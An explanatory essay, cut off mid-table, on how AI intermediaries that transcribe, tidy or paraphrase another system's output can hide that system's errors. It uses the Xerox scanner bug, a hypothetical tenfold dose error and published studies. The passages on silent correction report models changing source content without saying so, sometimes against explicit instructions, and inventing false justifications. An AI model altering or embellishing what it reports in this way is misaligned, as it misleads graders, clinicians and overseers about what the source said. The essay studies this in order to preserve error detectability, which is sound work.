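# Keeping errors detectable when an AI reformats another system's output

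## How an intermediary can hide a mistake

AI models often stand between a system that produces an answer and the person who acts on it. For example, one program estimates a drug dose, and a second turns the estimate into a readable note for the ward. Or a student works out an integral by hand, and a model types it up for the grader. The source system is the system, instrument or person that produced the answer. The intermediary is the AI model that reworks it. The reader is the person or model that has to decide whether to rely on the reworked text.

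When a source system makes a mistake, its answer may contain signs of the mistake, such as two figures that disagree, an impossible value, or a hedge (wording that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "may"). An error cue is any feature that is more common in wrong outputs than in right ones. An intermediary that improves the text can remove these cues without correcting the mistake.

### The Xerox scanners

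The effect does not depend on AI. In July 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. The copy was crisp, but it gave all three areas as 14.13 (Ted Chiang, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, 2023).

In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the computer scientist David Kriesel traces the fault to how the machines saved memory. The software cut each page into small image patches and grouped those that looked alike. It then stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. If the matching was too loose, a 6 could be grouped with the 8s, and the file would show a well-formed 8 in its place. Kriesel had switched text recognition off, so the machine was swapping pieces of the image, not misreading characters. A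 lossless version of the technique also stores the small differences between each original patch and its replacement, but Xerox seems to have left that step out.

A blurred digit would have been safer than a sharp, incorrect one. As Chiang points out, if the machines had produced blurry pages, everyone would have known that the copies were inaccurate. Readers would also have known which number to check against the paper original, whereas they had no reason to check a sharp 8.

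The errors were noticeable because they conflicted with the rest of the page. On the floor plan, a room of about 22 square metres was next to a much larger one marked 14. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, and someone noticed because such columns usually run in ascending order. Errors in numbers with nothing nearby to compare them with could not be caught this way. A second scan would not always have helped either. One of the two scanner models Kriesel tried made different errors on each run, but the other made the same errors every time, so two wrong copies would have matched.

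The bug was eight years old and present in hundreds of thousands of machines when Kriesel published it. Xerox took some days to recognize its extent. On 7 August 2013, Xerox vice-president Rick Dastin assured customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that the factory settings would not substitute characters. Four days later he wrote that a software bug could still cause substitutions in both the default and highest-quality modes. By then Kriesel had found altered numbers at every setting, as he reported in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*. Xerox released the first patches on 22 August.

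The older scans remained, and nobody can tell from these files which digits were on the paper. In *Conference call with Xerox*, Kriesel saw only two remedies. One was to remove the lossy method from the machines. The other was to make users dismiss a warning at every scan and to print a watermark on the file for later readers. Such a watermark is a poor substitute for blur because it marks every digit on the page as equally doubtful, but the warning stays with the document.

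### Kinds of reformatting

In the Xerox case, the intermediary both made the mistake and hid it. With an AI intermediary, the mistake may already be in the input. Most AI intermediaries are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which write by making one prediction after another. Their output is fluent almost regardless of what they are given. Chiang compared them to a compressed image that has lost information but looks just as sharp.

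People give intermediaries jobs that allow different amounts of change. Transcription should change nothing. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Irvine, in which a language model converted students' handwritten calculus into typeset formulas and another model call graded the result. Cleanup fixes spelling and layout and removes stray marks. A summary leaves things out on purpose. A paraphrase puts the same content in other words, sometimes simpler ones, as when a model rewrites a radiologist's sentence for a patient. An explanation has to add reasons, which the source system may never have given. A single request to "tidy this up" may produce cleanup, paraphrase and a little explanation in the same sentence.

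### One wrong dose, rewritten four ways

Suppose a weak model estimates the dose of a hypothetical drug as "5 mg/kg, so about 3,500 mg for a 70 kg adult (?)". Five times seventy is 350, so the stated dose is ten times too high. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* lists miscalculation and misplaced decimal points as causes of real dosing errors of tenfold or more.

The line is wrong, but readers can detect the error. The line ends in a question mark, which signals doubt, and it includes its working, a very short example of what researchers call a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out on the way to its answer. Anyone who checks the multiplication will find that the figures don't agree. A pharmacist who knows the drug might also question such a large number.

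Now a second model receives the line with a request to make it presentable. Here are four things it might do.

| What the intermediary does | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Corrects the product | 5 mg/kg, so 350 mg for a 70 kg adult. |
| Drops the question mark | 5 mg/kg, so about 3,500 mg for a 70 kg adult. |
| Omits the working | About 3,500 mg for a 70 kg adult (?) |
| Supplies a reason | The daily dose is 5 mg/kg, but a 70 kg adult starts with a single loading dose of about 3,500 mg, which brings the drug quickly to an effective level. |

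Without the question mark, a reader can still find the error because the rate, the weight and the product are all shown, but nothing prompts them to look. How much that matters depends on the reader's habits. Hospitals try to make the check routine when doses are based on body weight, as most children's doses are. In *Preventing pediatric medication errors* (2008), the Joint Commission asked for prescriptions to show both the calculated dose and its basis, such as milligrams per kilogram, so that a pharmacist or nurse could independently check the calculation. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care gives much the same advice in its *Paediatric prescribing position statement* (2024). A reader with that training would probably catch the 3,500, but one who checks only what looks doubtful would miss it.

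Many hedged claims can't be checked with arithmetic. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a radiology report offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A language model's paraphrase dropped the hedge and attributed the space to the disease. A clinician with only the paraphrase has no sign that the explanation was uncertain, and would have to go back to the report or the scan to find out.

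**Without the working**, the reader knows that something is doubtful but can't tell what. They can still divide 3,500 by 70 to get 50 mg/kg and compare that with a reference book, if they have one that covers the drug. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, a study of children's prescriptions in Saudi Arabia, found that the method pharmacists described most often for catching dose errors was recalculating from the child's weight. They also compared prescriptions with published reference doses. But the reader can no longer see that the source's answer contradicted itself, or that the source had the right rate and made a mistake in the multiplication. Shortening the rewrite to "about 3,500 mg (?)" would remove the weight as well, so the reader couldn't work out the dose per kilogram.

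If the intermediary explains the wrong dose by calling it a loading dose, the reader is worse off than if it had only removed the question mark, even though the rate and the weight are still on the page. Doctors do give some drugs in a large first dose followed by smaller ones, so a reader who multiplies and gets 350 has a plausible explanation for the 3,500. The multiplication no longer exposes the error. The reader would have to look up whether this drug calls for a loading dose, and of what size, which takes longer and requires better references. The explanation is also a second false statement, one that the source system never made, and the reader can't tell which system wrote it.

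An intermediary can hide a mistake without intending to deceive. A model that has to turn "5 mg/kg" and "3,500 mg" into one coherent sentence may well join them with whatever wording usually connects two such figures. Training can make this more likely. In preference optimization, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to favour answers like the preferred ones. If the preferred answers are mostly the ones that read smoothly, the model learns to write smoothly and can easily drop a stray "(?)".

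The reader who chooses the better answer or checks the finished text may be a model. Researchers call a large language model (LLM) that grades text an LLM judge. The errors it catches depend on the question it is asked. Belem and colleagues showed a judge each original and its rewrite, without saying which was which, and asked which expressed its main finding with greater certainty. That question is suited to detecting a dropped question mark, but it doesn't test whether 3,500 has changed to 350.

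### Why the correct rewrite also hides something

Of the four rewrites, only "5 mg/kg, so 350 mg for a 70 kg adult" gives the patient the right dose. Someone who needs a single dose is better off with it than with the original line, and any account of the harm has to start from this benefit.

Silent correction is when an intermediary changes what a source says towards what the intermediary takes to be right, without telling the reader. It can lead the reader to believe that an unreliable source is reliable. Suppose a weak source model gets 20 in every 100 doses wrong, 15 because it multiplies badly and 5 because it starts from a wrong rate. The intermediary redoes every multiplication and fixes all 15. This check can't catch the other 5, because a line like "50 mg/kg, so 3,500 mg for a 70 kg adult" is internally consistent even if the rate is wrong. The reader therefore sees 95 correct doses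 and 5 wrong ones that look exactly like them.

For a reader who will only ever use the two models together, 95 per cent is a true figure and a real improvement on 80. But the repaired text hides the simple multiplication errors that the weak model made in about one dose out of seven. A reader who had seen those errors would have looked up the model's rates instead of trusting them, and so would have checked the 5 doses that are still wrong. The 95 per cent figure also applies only to the two models together. A hospital that connects the weak model to some other program, or replaces the intermediary with a cheaper one, goes back to 80 per cent accuracy without having known that the weak model was that inaccurate.

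People also hide one another's mistakes by quietly fixing them. *Managing routine exceptions* (2002), based on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses in nine hospitals, found that the nurses dealt with the immediate symptoms of problems and did not try to change the causes. ECRI's *Reporting and Second-Order Problem Solving Can Turn Short-Term Fixes into Long-Term Remedies* cites similar research in which 93% of nurses took the quick fix. A quick fix helps the current patient, but it gives the hospital and the colleagues who contributed to the problem no chance to learn from it. The developers of the weak model are in the same position as the hospital if the intermediary corrects every wrong product before it reaches the ward, because they receive no complaints.

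In some settings, the reader needs to see the source's mistakes. If a student's error has been corrected in the transcript, the grader will give marks for mathematics that the student did not do. Yu and colleagues found that their transcribing model occasionally corrected errors, even when explicitly told not to.

The intermediary also can't tell from the contradiction in the original line which number to change, because a contradiction shows only that at least one of its parts is wrong. Here the product was wrong and the rate was right. If the proper rate had been 50 mg/kg, the 5 would have been the error and 3,500 mg the correct dose, and the same correction would have given the patient a tenth of what they needed.

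## What it means for an error to stay detectable

Error detectability is how well a given reader can tell wrong outputs from right ones. It depends on the reader as well as the text. A pharmacist who multiplies 5 by 70 will catch the error in a 3,500 mg dose, but a patient who reads only the final figure will not. To measure detectability, a researcher has to specify the reader, the time and reference material they have, and the set of outputs they are judging. The set matters because a cue such as a question mark beside one wrong dose means little until someone knows how often the source also puts question marks beside right ones.

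*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, similarly describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. Success depends on whether the person can notice the relevant cues and tell them apart. How they interpret a cue depends on their experience, their prior beliefs and how bad they consider each kind of mistake.

An intermediary keeps errors detectable for a reader if that reader can tell the source's wrong outputs from its right ones at least as well by reading the rewrites as by reading the originals.

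### Sensitivity and criterion

A reader who rejected every output would catch every error, so counting the errors caught doesn't show how well a reader tells wrong outputs from correct ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, uses two numbers instead. It assumes that each output arouses some suspicion, and that the reader calls an output wrong when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

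Both numbers come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the reader calls wrong, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the reader calls wrong. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the formulas, as set out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. A d′ of zero means the reader can't tell errors from correct content at all. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to call things wrong, and a negative c means the reader does so readily.

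Suppose a source system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. One cue, such as two figures that disagree, appears in 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, and the reader rejects every output that has it. Now suppose an intermediary tidies the outputs before the reader sees them, and removes the cue from five in six of the outputs that have it, whether they are right or wrong.

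| | Originals | After cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 60 | 10 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 45 | 7.5 |
| Share of rejected outputs that are wrong | 57% | 57% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| Share of all verdicts that are correct | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.90 | 1.11 |
| Criterion c | 0.70 | 1.84 |

The reader now misses 90 errors instead of 40, and would have trouble noticing. Checking the rejected outputs would show that 57% are wrong, exactly as before. There are far fewer of them, which looks like an improvement in the source. Overall accuracy hardly changes, because 900 of the outputs are right and the reader accepts nearly all of them. The error rate has doubled among the accepted outputs, which few people check.

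Both numbers changed, so part of the effect resembles a reader becoming more lenient. Leniency alone would have done much less harm. A reader who kept the original sensitivity of 1.90 and raised the threshold until only 7.5 false alarms remained would still catch about 31 errors, compared with 10 after the cleanup.

An experiment on AI reviewers showed the opposite pattern, in which the criterion moves and sensitivity doesn't. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. They kept the recommendations and customer reviews the same but varied the accompanying account of how the assistant had checked its work. When the customer reviews didn't identify the restaurant, a more elaborate account lowered the models' accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. Their hit rate stayed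 at 99% or above and d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68, but false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and c moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The models had become more suspicious but no worse at detecting errors. A user could correct this by changing how much proof the models require, but that wouldn't help a reader who has lost the cues needed to detect errors.

The review that exposed each error was always on the screen, and the models caught almost every error. The experiment therefore can't show whether an elaborate account would hide a subtler mistake.

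### What a rewrite can add

Could a better intermediary have tidied the outputs and made the errors easier to find? If it works from the output alone, there is a limit. Let E record whether the source's output is wrong, let Y be the output, and let Y′ be the rewrite. The mutual information I(E;Y) is the amount, in bits, by which seeing Y reduces an ideal reader's uncertainty about E. When the intermediary sees only Y,

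I(E;Y′) ≤ I(E;Y).

This is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It holds for any intermediary, however capable, including one that chooses its wording at random. In the cleanup example, a reader who knows only that one output in ten is wrong starts with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The cue removes about 0.13 bits of that uncertainty in the originals and about 0.02 bits after cleanup.

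In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the theorem to the messages that language models pass to one another. They prove that the best method of judging outputs from the originals is right at least as often as the best method of judging them from rewrites. This is because a person with the original could run the same intermediary on it, apply any method that works from rewrites to the result, and be right exactly as often.

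The theorem concerns a reader who gets the rewrite in place of the original. An ideal reader who gets both can ignore the rewrite, but also gains nothing from it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and its prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal reader who already has the inputs and the prediction.

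Yet rewrites and explanations do sometimes help people find errors. There are two ways this can happen.

An intermediary with outside knowledge can expose an error that nobody could find in the original line. For example, the patient's chart might show a weight of 17 kg where the source used 70 kg. The inequality still applies, but the limit is now the information in the output and the chart together.

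Real readers don't extract everything a text contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, which sets no limit on computation, the encrypted text has as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the encrypted text is nearly useless to real readers, whose computing power is limited.

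Their measure starts from a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Applied to errors, H_V(E) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can reach when it guesses E without seeing the output, and H_V(E|Y) is the lowest it can reach with the output. The penalty is the logarithmic one that underlies ordinary information theory, so a confident wrong guess costs a great deal. The usable information is the difference:

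I_V(Y→E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E|Y)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method, but if V contains only what a nurse can do in ten seconds, a rewrite may have more usable information than the original. For example, a rewrite could say, "The source gives 5 mg/kg and 70 kg, which makes 350 mg, but states 3,500 mg." An ideal reader would already have worked this out from the original, but a hurried nurse could miss that the figures disagree.

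Xu and colleagues describe such gains as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes this, because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The second account is more precise, since the theorem concerns what an ideal reader could extract. It also makes the practical limit clearer. An intermediary that sees only the output can help a real reader extract more from it, but not more than an ideal reader could extract from the original output.

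A language model's general knowledge can fall under either heading, depending on the reader. The theorem's ideal reader already knows every fact that stays the same across cases, including the standard dose of each drug. Recalling such a fact adds nothing for that reader, but it helps a nurse without a reference book a lot.

An explanation can also help real readers without the evidence in it being the main reason. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced a model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Most of the benefit may therefore not have come from the evidence in the highlighted words. When people judged whether the writers of product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points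 in two sets of reviews.

Small changes of format can also make evidence harder to use. In half of their trials, Chen and colleagues tagged each review with the name of its restaurant. With the most elaborate account of checking, one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, wrongly rejected 65% of correct recommendations when the tags were present and 96% when they were absent, although the text of the reviews was identical. A summary that lists all complaints about price together, without saying which restaurant each is about, would cause the same problem.

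### A score for explanations

Most outputs from a good model are right, so a test of detectability must not reward readers who accept everything. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called balanced verifiability, or v_bal, for the explanations that models give with their answers. Raters judge whether each answer is correct, first from the question and answer alone, then with the explanation as well. The researchers sort the cases into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the verdict without the explanation was right. They then compute the share of verdicts in each group that are correct once the rater has the explanation, and v_bal is the unweighted average of the four shares.

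The figures below are for DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They are averages over three smaller language models that served as raters.

| | Verdict without explanation was right | Verdict without explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.991 | 0.950 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.263 | 0.073 |

The average is 0.569, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% of the problems correctly, so a rater who accepted every answer would have been right that often. On v_bal, however, that rater scores 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, for an average of 0.5. A rater who rejects every answer also averages 0.5. Splitting the cases by the earlier verdict also guards against a rater who ignores the explanation and repeats that verdict, because that rater scores 1 in the left column and 0 in the right, which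 again averages 0.5.

The bottom left cell is the most worrying. It covers wrong answers that the raters had recognized as wrong without an explanation. When they saw the explanation, only 26% of their verdicts were still correct. Some of that drop may be because the raters had a short scratchpad for reasoning when they saw only the answer, but had to decide at once when they saw the explanation.

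Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it came closest to how people judged. Nineteen university students who had passed a screening test judged answers to competition mathematics problems from a set of 40. Each student judged eight problems with the answer alone and eight others with an explanation too, without scratch paper or a calculator. The researchers measured how well the language models agreed with the students using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With the answer alone, kappa was 0.07 when the models answered at once and 0.48 when they could reason first. With the explanation, it was 0.50. A kappa of about 0.5 is more often described as moderate agreement, though the paper calls it high. It supports using models to compare large numbers of explanations more strongly than it supports trusting their judgment of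 any one.

The explanations did not help the students, whose accuracy was 0.836 without them and 0.809 with them. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the gap is roughly four judgments and could easily be chance. For the language models answering at once, the same explanations raised accuracy from 0.550 to 0.848. Letting the models reason for themselves, without explanations, raised it to 0.850. This is what the idea of usable information would predict, because the explanations supplied reasoning that the models had no room to do and that the students could already do much of themselves.

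### Accuracy, faithfulness, calibration and readability

Accuracy is how often the source is right, and it is a poor guide to whether a reader can find the remaining errors. OLMo2-7B, a much smaller model than DeepSeek-V3, solved 75.4% of the same word problems but scored 0.760 on v_bal. When its answers were wrong, raters who had already seen the error still rejected the answer 72% of the time after reading the explanation. The two models failed on different problems, and the problems a strong model gets wrong may also be harder to judge, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of the explanations alone.

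**Faithfulness** is agreement between the rewrite and the source, whether or not the source is true. The earlier rewrite that omitted the working was faithful about the dose but kept readers from seeing the contradiction. Adding a note that 5 times 70 is 350 exposes the error, even though that statement isn't in the source.

A source is **calibrated** if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are wrong. Conversely, a model that reports 0.99 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one is badly overconfident, but a reader who learned the pattern could tell exactly which answers were wrong.

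*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calculates how many correct answers are lost when a developer reduces errors by withholding a model's doubtful answers. The calculation uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and published results for language models average about 0.71. At that level, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding 52% of the correct answers, even if the confidence scores were well calibrated. Hedged wording has the same problem. When Zhu and colleagues reworded a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain, v_bal usually rose by less than 0.02, and hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging only the doubtful ones.

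**Readability** is how easily a reader can follow the text. In another test, a model shortened explanations by cutting repetition and filler, with instructions to keep every step, every number and the final answer. On grade-school problems, this lowered v_bal by 0.058 to 0.080 for all three models whose explanations were shortened. For one of them, Llama 3.1-8B, raters' success on the wrong answers they had originally missed fell from 56% to 37%. Shortening made little difference on competition problems and slightly helped one model on general-knowledge questions. Making text easier to read sometimes makes it easier to check, but an editor can't assume that it will.

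### Three hard cases

If an intermediary silently corrects every wrong dose, the delivered notes contain no errors, so their hit rate is undefined. But none of the source's errors can be detected from those notes. Anyone measuring detectability therefore has to specify whether "wrong" refers to the delivered text or to the source's output.

Partial correction can still make it look as if the intermediary hid errors. In the earlier example of a weak model with 20 wrong doses in 100, a reader who checks the multiplication catches the 15 wrong products but misses the 5 doses with a wrong rate. If the intermediary fixes the 15, the same reader catches none of the remaining errors. The share of wrong doses caught drops from 75% to zero, even though the 5 were just as hard to spot before. To find out whether the intermediary hid an error, a tester has to compare the same output before and after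 the rewrite.

If typos are equally common in right and wrong outputs and unrelated to other cues, deleting them removes no information about errors. It can also help a reader who wrongly treats typos as a warning. Suppose 20% of the 1,000 outputs in the cleanup example contain a typo, and the reader rejects anything with either a typo or the real cue. That reader catches 68 errors and raises 216 false alarms, for a d′ of 1.17. If the intermediary removes only the typos, the reader catches 60 errors with 45 false alarms, and d′ rises to 1.90. The eight errors no longer caught had been found by luck. But an intermediary can't tell by looking at a typo whether it is unrelated to errors. In notes by a tired clinician, spelling mistakes and dosing mistakes might well occur together, and the typo would then be a real cue.

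Some errors are detectable only by experts. A pharmacist may know at once that 3,500 mg is far too much of a particular drug, but a patient who has never heard of the drug wouldn't notice. If the intermediary changes "3,500 mg" to "the prescribed amount", a test with patients would find no harm, because they had little or no ability to detect the error in the first place. But if a patient shows the reformatted note to a pharmacist, the pharmacist can no longer see the error either.

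## When the intermediary corrects its source without saying so

Silent correction is easiest to measure in transcription, where nothing is supposed to change. A researcher can plant errors in the source and count the places where the copy differs from it.

Many organizations now transcribe documents with vision-language models, which combine an image reader with a large language model. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) works character by character and has no language model to predict what a word should be. A vision-language model will often transcribe "prbolem" as "problem".

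### Reading or rewriting

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested 15 systems on pages with deliberate misspellings. They took 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters in each, and laid each one out as a clean, legible page. They scored the systems against the altered text, so correcting a misspelling counted as an error.

The words were altered in three ways. Scrambling reordered the inner letters, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Visual substitution replaced some letters with similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and random substitution replaced every letter ("xkpmewqi"). The general-purpose models were asked to extract the text, with no mention of mistakes.

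The main measure was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words on the page. The table shows results for six of the systems on English pages with scrambled words. Tesseract is a traditional OCR program, olmOCR-2-7B is a vision-language model specialized for documents, and the other four are general-purpose models. A number such as 4B in a model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

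| System | Rise in word error rate (points) | Share of errors on scrambled words that restored the original | Error rate on normally spelled words, clean page → scrambled page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.13 | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
| Tesseract | 0.17 | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 24% | 0.73% → 2.45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.31 | 31% | 0.40% → 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 3.42 | 59% | 0.42% → 3.76% |
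| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.90 | 46% | 1.34% → 7.89% |

Word error rate counts a new jumble of letters and a restored word as equal errors. But a reader can see that the jumble is wrong and knows to check the original, while the restored word looks right and gives them no reason to check.

Lee and colleagues describe the restored words as shares of all scrambled words, but their categories of error add up to 100%, which would mean that no word was copied correctly. If the figures are shares of errors instead, the reported error rates imply that Qwen3-VL-4B restored about 1% of scrambled words and InternVL3.5-4B about 5%. An average page had about 44 scrambled words, so Qwen3-VL-4B would make about one silent correction every two pages and InternVL3.5-4B about two on every page.

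Qwen3-VL-4B made most of its errors on words that weren't scrambled. On a typical scrambled page, it got about 2 of the 44 scrambled words wrong and about 16 of the 555 others. On a clean page, it made two or three errors in total. A reader who notices an error the model introduced may well blame the source.

A test on clean pages wouldn't have predicted this. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both misread 0.35% of words on clean pages. When some of the words were scrambled, the error rate on the unscrambled words rose to 0.41% for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.18% for Qwen3.5-4B.

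To find out when a model restores a misspelled word, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of those with lookalike letters, but none of the randomly replaced ones. It gave the scrambled words more attention than the originals at several stages of processing, so it hadn't overlooked the misspellings. Restoration depended on how far the misspelling changed the model's internal representation of the word. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter whose representations had changed least, and all 20 had seven letters or fewer.

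The model restored words only when the intended word was still recognizable. A reader of such a transcript would see the source's large errors but miss some of its small ones.

The misspellings were artificial, the pages were computer-made, and the results varied by language. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B made no more errors on altered pages than on clean ones. Larger models weren't consistently worse. Altered text did the most harm to the 4-billion-parameter model among four sizes of Qwen3-VL, and to the smallest model, at 0.8 billion, among five sizes of Qwen3.5.

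In a separate test on English pages, Lee and colleagues warned two models that the page might contain typos and told them to transcribe everything exactly, without correcting any words. This reduced the extra errors by about 30–50%. With scrambled words, for example, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate rose by 1.07 percentage points instead of 2.04. However, error rates on clean pages increased from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.25% to 0.34% for Qwen3.5-4B.

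Errors also fell by about a third on pages with random substitutions, which Qwen3-VL-4B never restored in the highlighting test. Part of the reduction probably came from fewer ordinary misreadings, so the reduction isn't a direct measure of silent correction.

### Students' mistakes

In the calculus trial at Irvine, a student working out a limit wrote "3 + 2 = 6". Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, transcribe the page three times without telling it to preserve mistakes. Two transcripts kept the 6, but the third had "3 + 2 = 5". A grader who saw only the third transcript would not have seen the student's error.

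After the researchers added an instruction not to correct errors or typos, the model kept the 6 on every further run. But despite the instruction, when another student wrote 3 to the power (4 − 1) in a denominator, the model changed the exponent to 4 + 3, as the formula required. Yu and colleagues report such corrections in under 2% of their samples. In a course that collects 4,000 answers, 2% would be 80 altered answers, and a reader couldn't tell from the transcripts which ones they were.

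Transcribing a page twice and comparing the results would expose a correction that happens on one run in three, but not one that happens on every run, like the errors the Xerox scanner repeated every time.

Circuit diagrams and longer derivations are harder to transcribe. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,334 handwritten homework solutions from 29 students in a university circuit analysis course. Experts transcribed 513 of the solutions almost verbatim for comparison with the models' versions.

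To check their automatic method of finding errors, the researchers had an expert go through 186 transcripts by GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-VL-Plus, 62 from each. The expert marked 326 errors, nearly two per transcript. Claude's transcripts had 152, GPT-5.1's had 107 and Qwen's had 67. The automatic method, which used Gemini-2.5-Pro as a judge, found 296 of these errors and raised 26 false alarms.

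These counts include every kind of misreading, and Sun and colleagues don't count silent corrections separately. Their categories are misread symbols, altered mathematical layout, misdescribed diagrams, and missing or mislabelled steps. But a misreading can be as hard to notice as a correction. In one of their examples, a student's ⅛ over (⅛ + 1/16) was transcribed as 8 over (8 + 16), which changed its value from two thirds to one third. Both expressions are well formed, so a grader with only the transcript would attribute the wrong value to the student.

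Many misreadings did not affect the grade, because they fell in parts of the solution that the grading criteria didn't cover. A correct grade is therefore weak evidence of a faithful transcript. Misreadings did more harm when grading was more detailed. In a case study, Sun and colleagues used the error patterns they had found to flag suspicious transcripts. Their system sent 3.3% of assignments to human graders and left the rest to GPT-5.1.

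### Recording the correction

Someone who asks for a clean version of a text may want an exact copy, mistakes included, or a corrected text that records each change. Editors of old manuscripts produce both. A diplomatic transcription keeps the scribe's mistakes, while a critical edition corrects them and lists the original readings in its notes.

Both are legitimate, and both preserve the evidence that the source made a mistake. For a corrected text, this follows from the information theory in the previous section. Let R be the record of changes, and let E, Y and Y′ stand for the error, the original and the rewrite, as before. If R gives the place and the original wording of every change, a reader can rebuild Y from Y′ and R. Together they must therefore contain at least as much information about the error as the original:

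I(E; Y′, R) ≥ I(E; Y)

If the intermediary doesn't record its corrections, different originals can lead to the same text. A reader who sees "350 mg" can't tell whether the source had 350 mg or 3,500 mg.

If the intermediary fixes the weak model's 15 wrong products and records each change, patients benefit as much as they would from silent correction. The reader also learns that the source is unreliable and can undo any correction that was itself a mistake.

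The record has to specify each correction. Like the watermark on the Xerox scans, a note such as "minor errors corrected" gives readers equal reason to doubt every line. For the calculus student, "3 + 2 = 5 (student wrote 6)" would be enough.

Copying and correcting are easy to confuse in practice. Yu and colleagues wanted copies, but they praised GPT-4.1-mini for supplying a pair of brackets that a student had left out, since a literal transcript could have unfairly lost the student marks. They rated a transcript acceptable if it was completely correct or good enough for grading. On a difficult set of solutions, 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's transcripts were acceptable, compared with 55% for Mathpix, a more literal OCR program. Supplying the brackets may well have been fair to the student, but the same use of context also turned a 6 into a 5. When changes are unmarked, the grader can't tell a fair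 repair from an unfair one.

### Claims that the model disbelieves

A misspelled word has an obvious correction, and so does a false statement if the model has learned that the opposite is true. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithConflict, a test that measures how often models change such statements when their task is only to report them.

The test has 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, and they differ only in the claim. The confirming version reports something the model is expected to believe, such as that babies should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, while the opposing version reports that they should sleep on their stomachs. The documents are written in a sober style so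 that a model can't dismiss them for looking unreliable.

The claims fall into three groups: 386 pairs on safety topics (health and science misinformation and social stereotypes), 248 on harmless facts and mathematics, and 306 on contested questions of history, politics and science, where a model should have no firm belief.

Each model had to summarize each document in one sentence. A separate language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, then sorted the summaries into eight types. In a check of 100 summaries, its judgments of faithfulness all matched the majority view of five human raters. The examples below are invented for the stomach-sleeping document.

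| Type of output | Example | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
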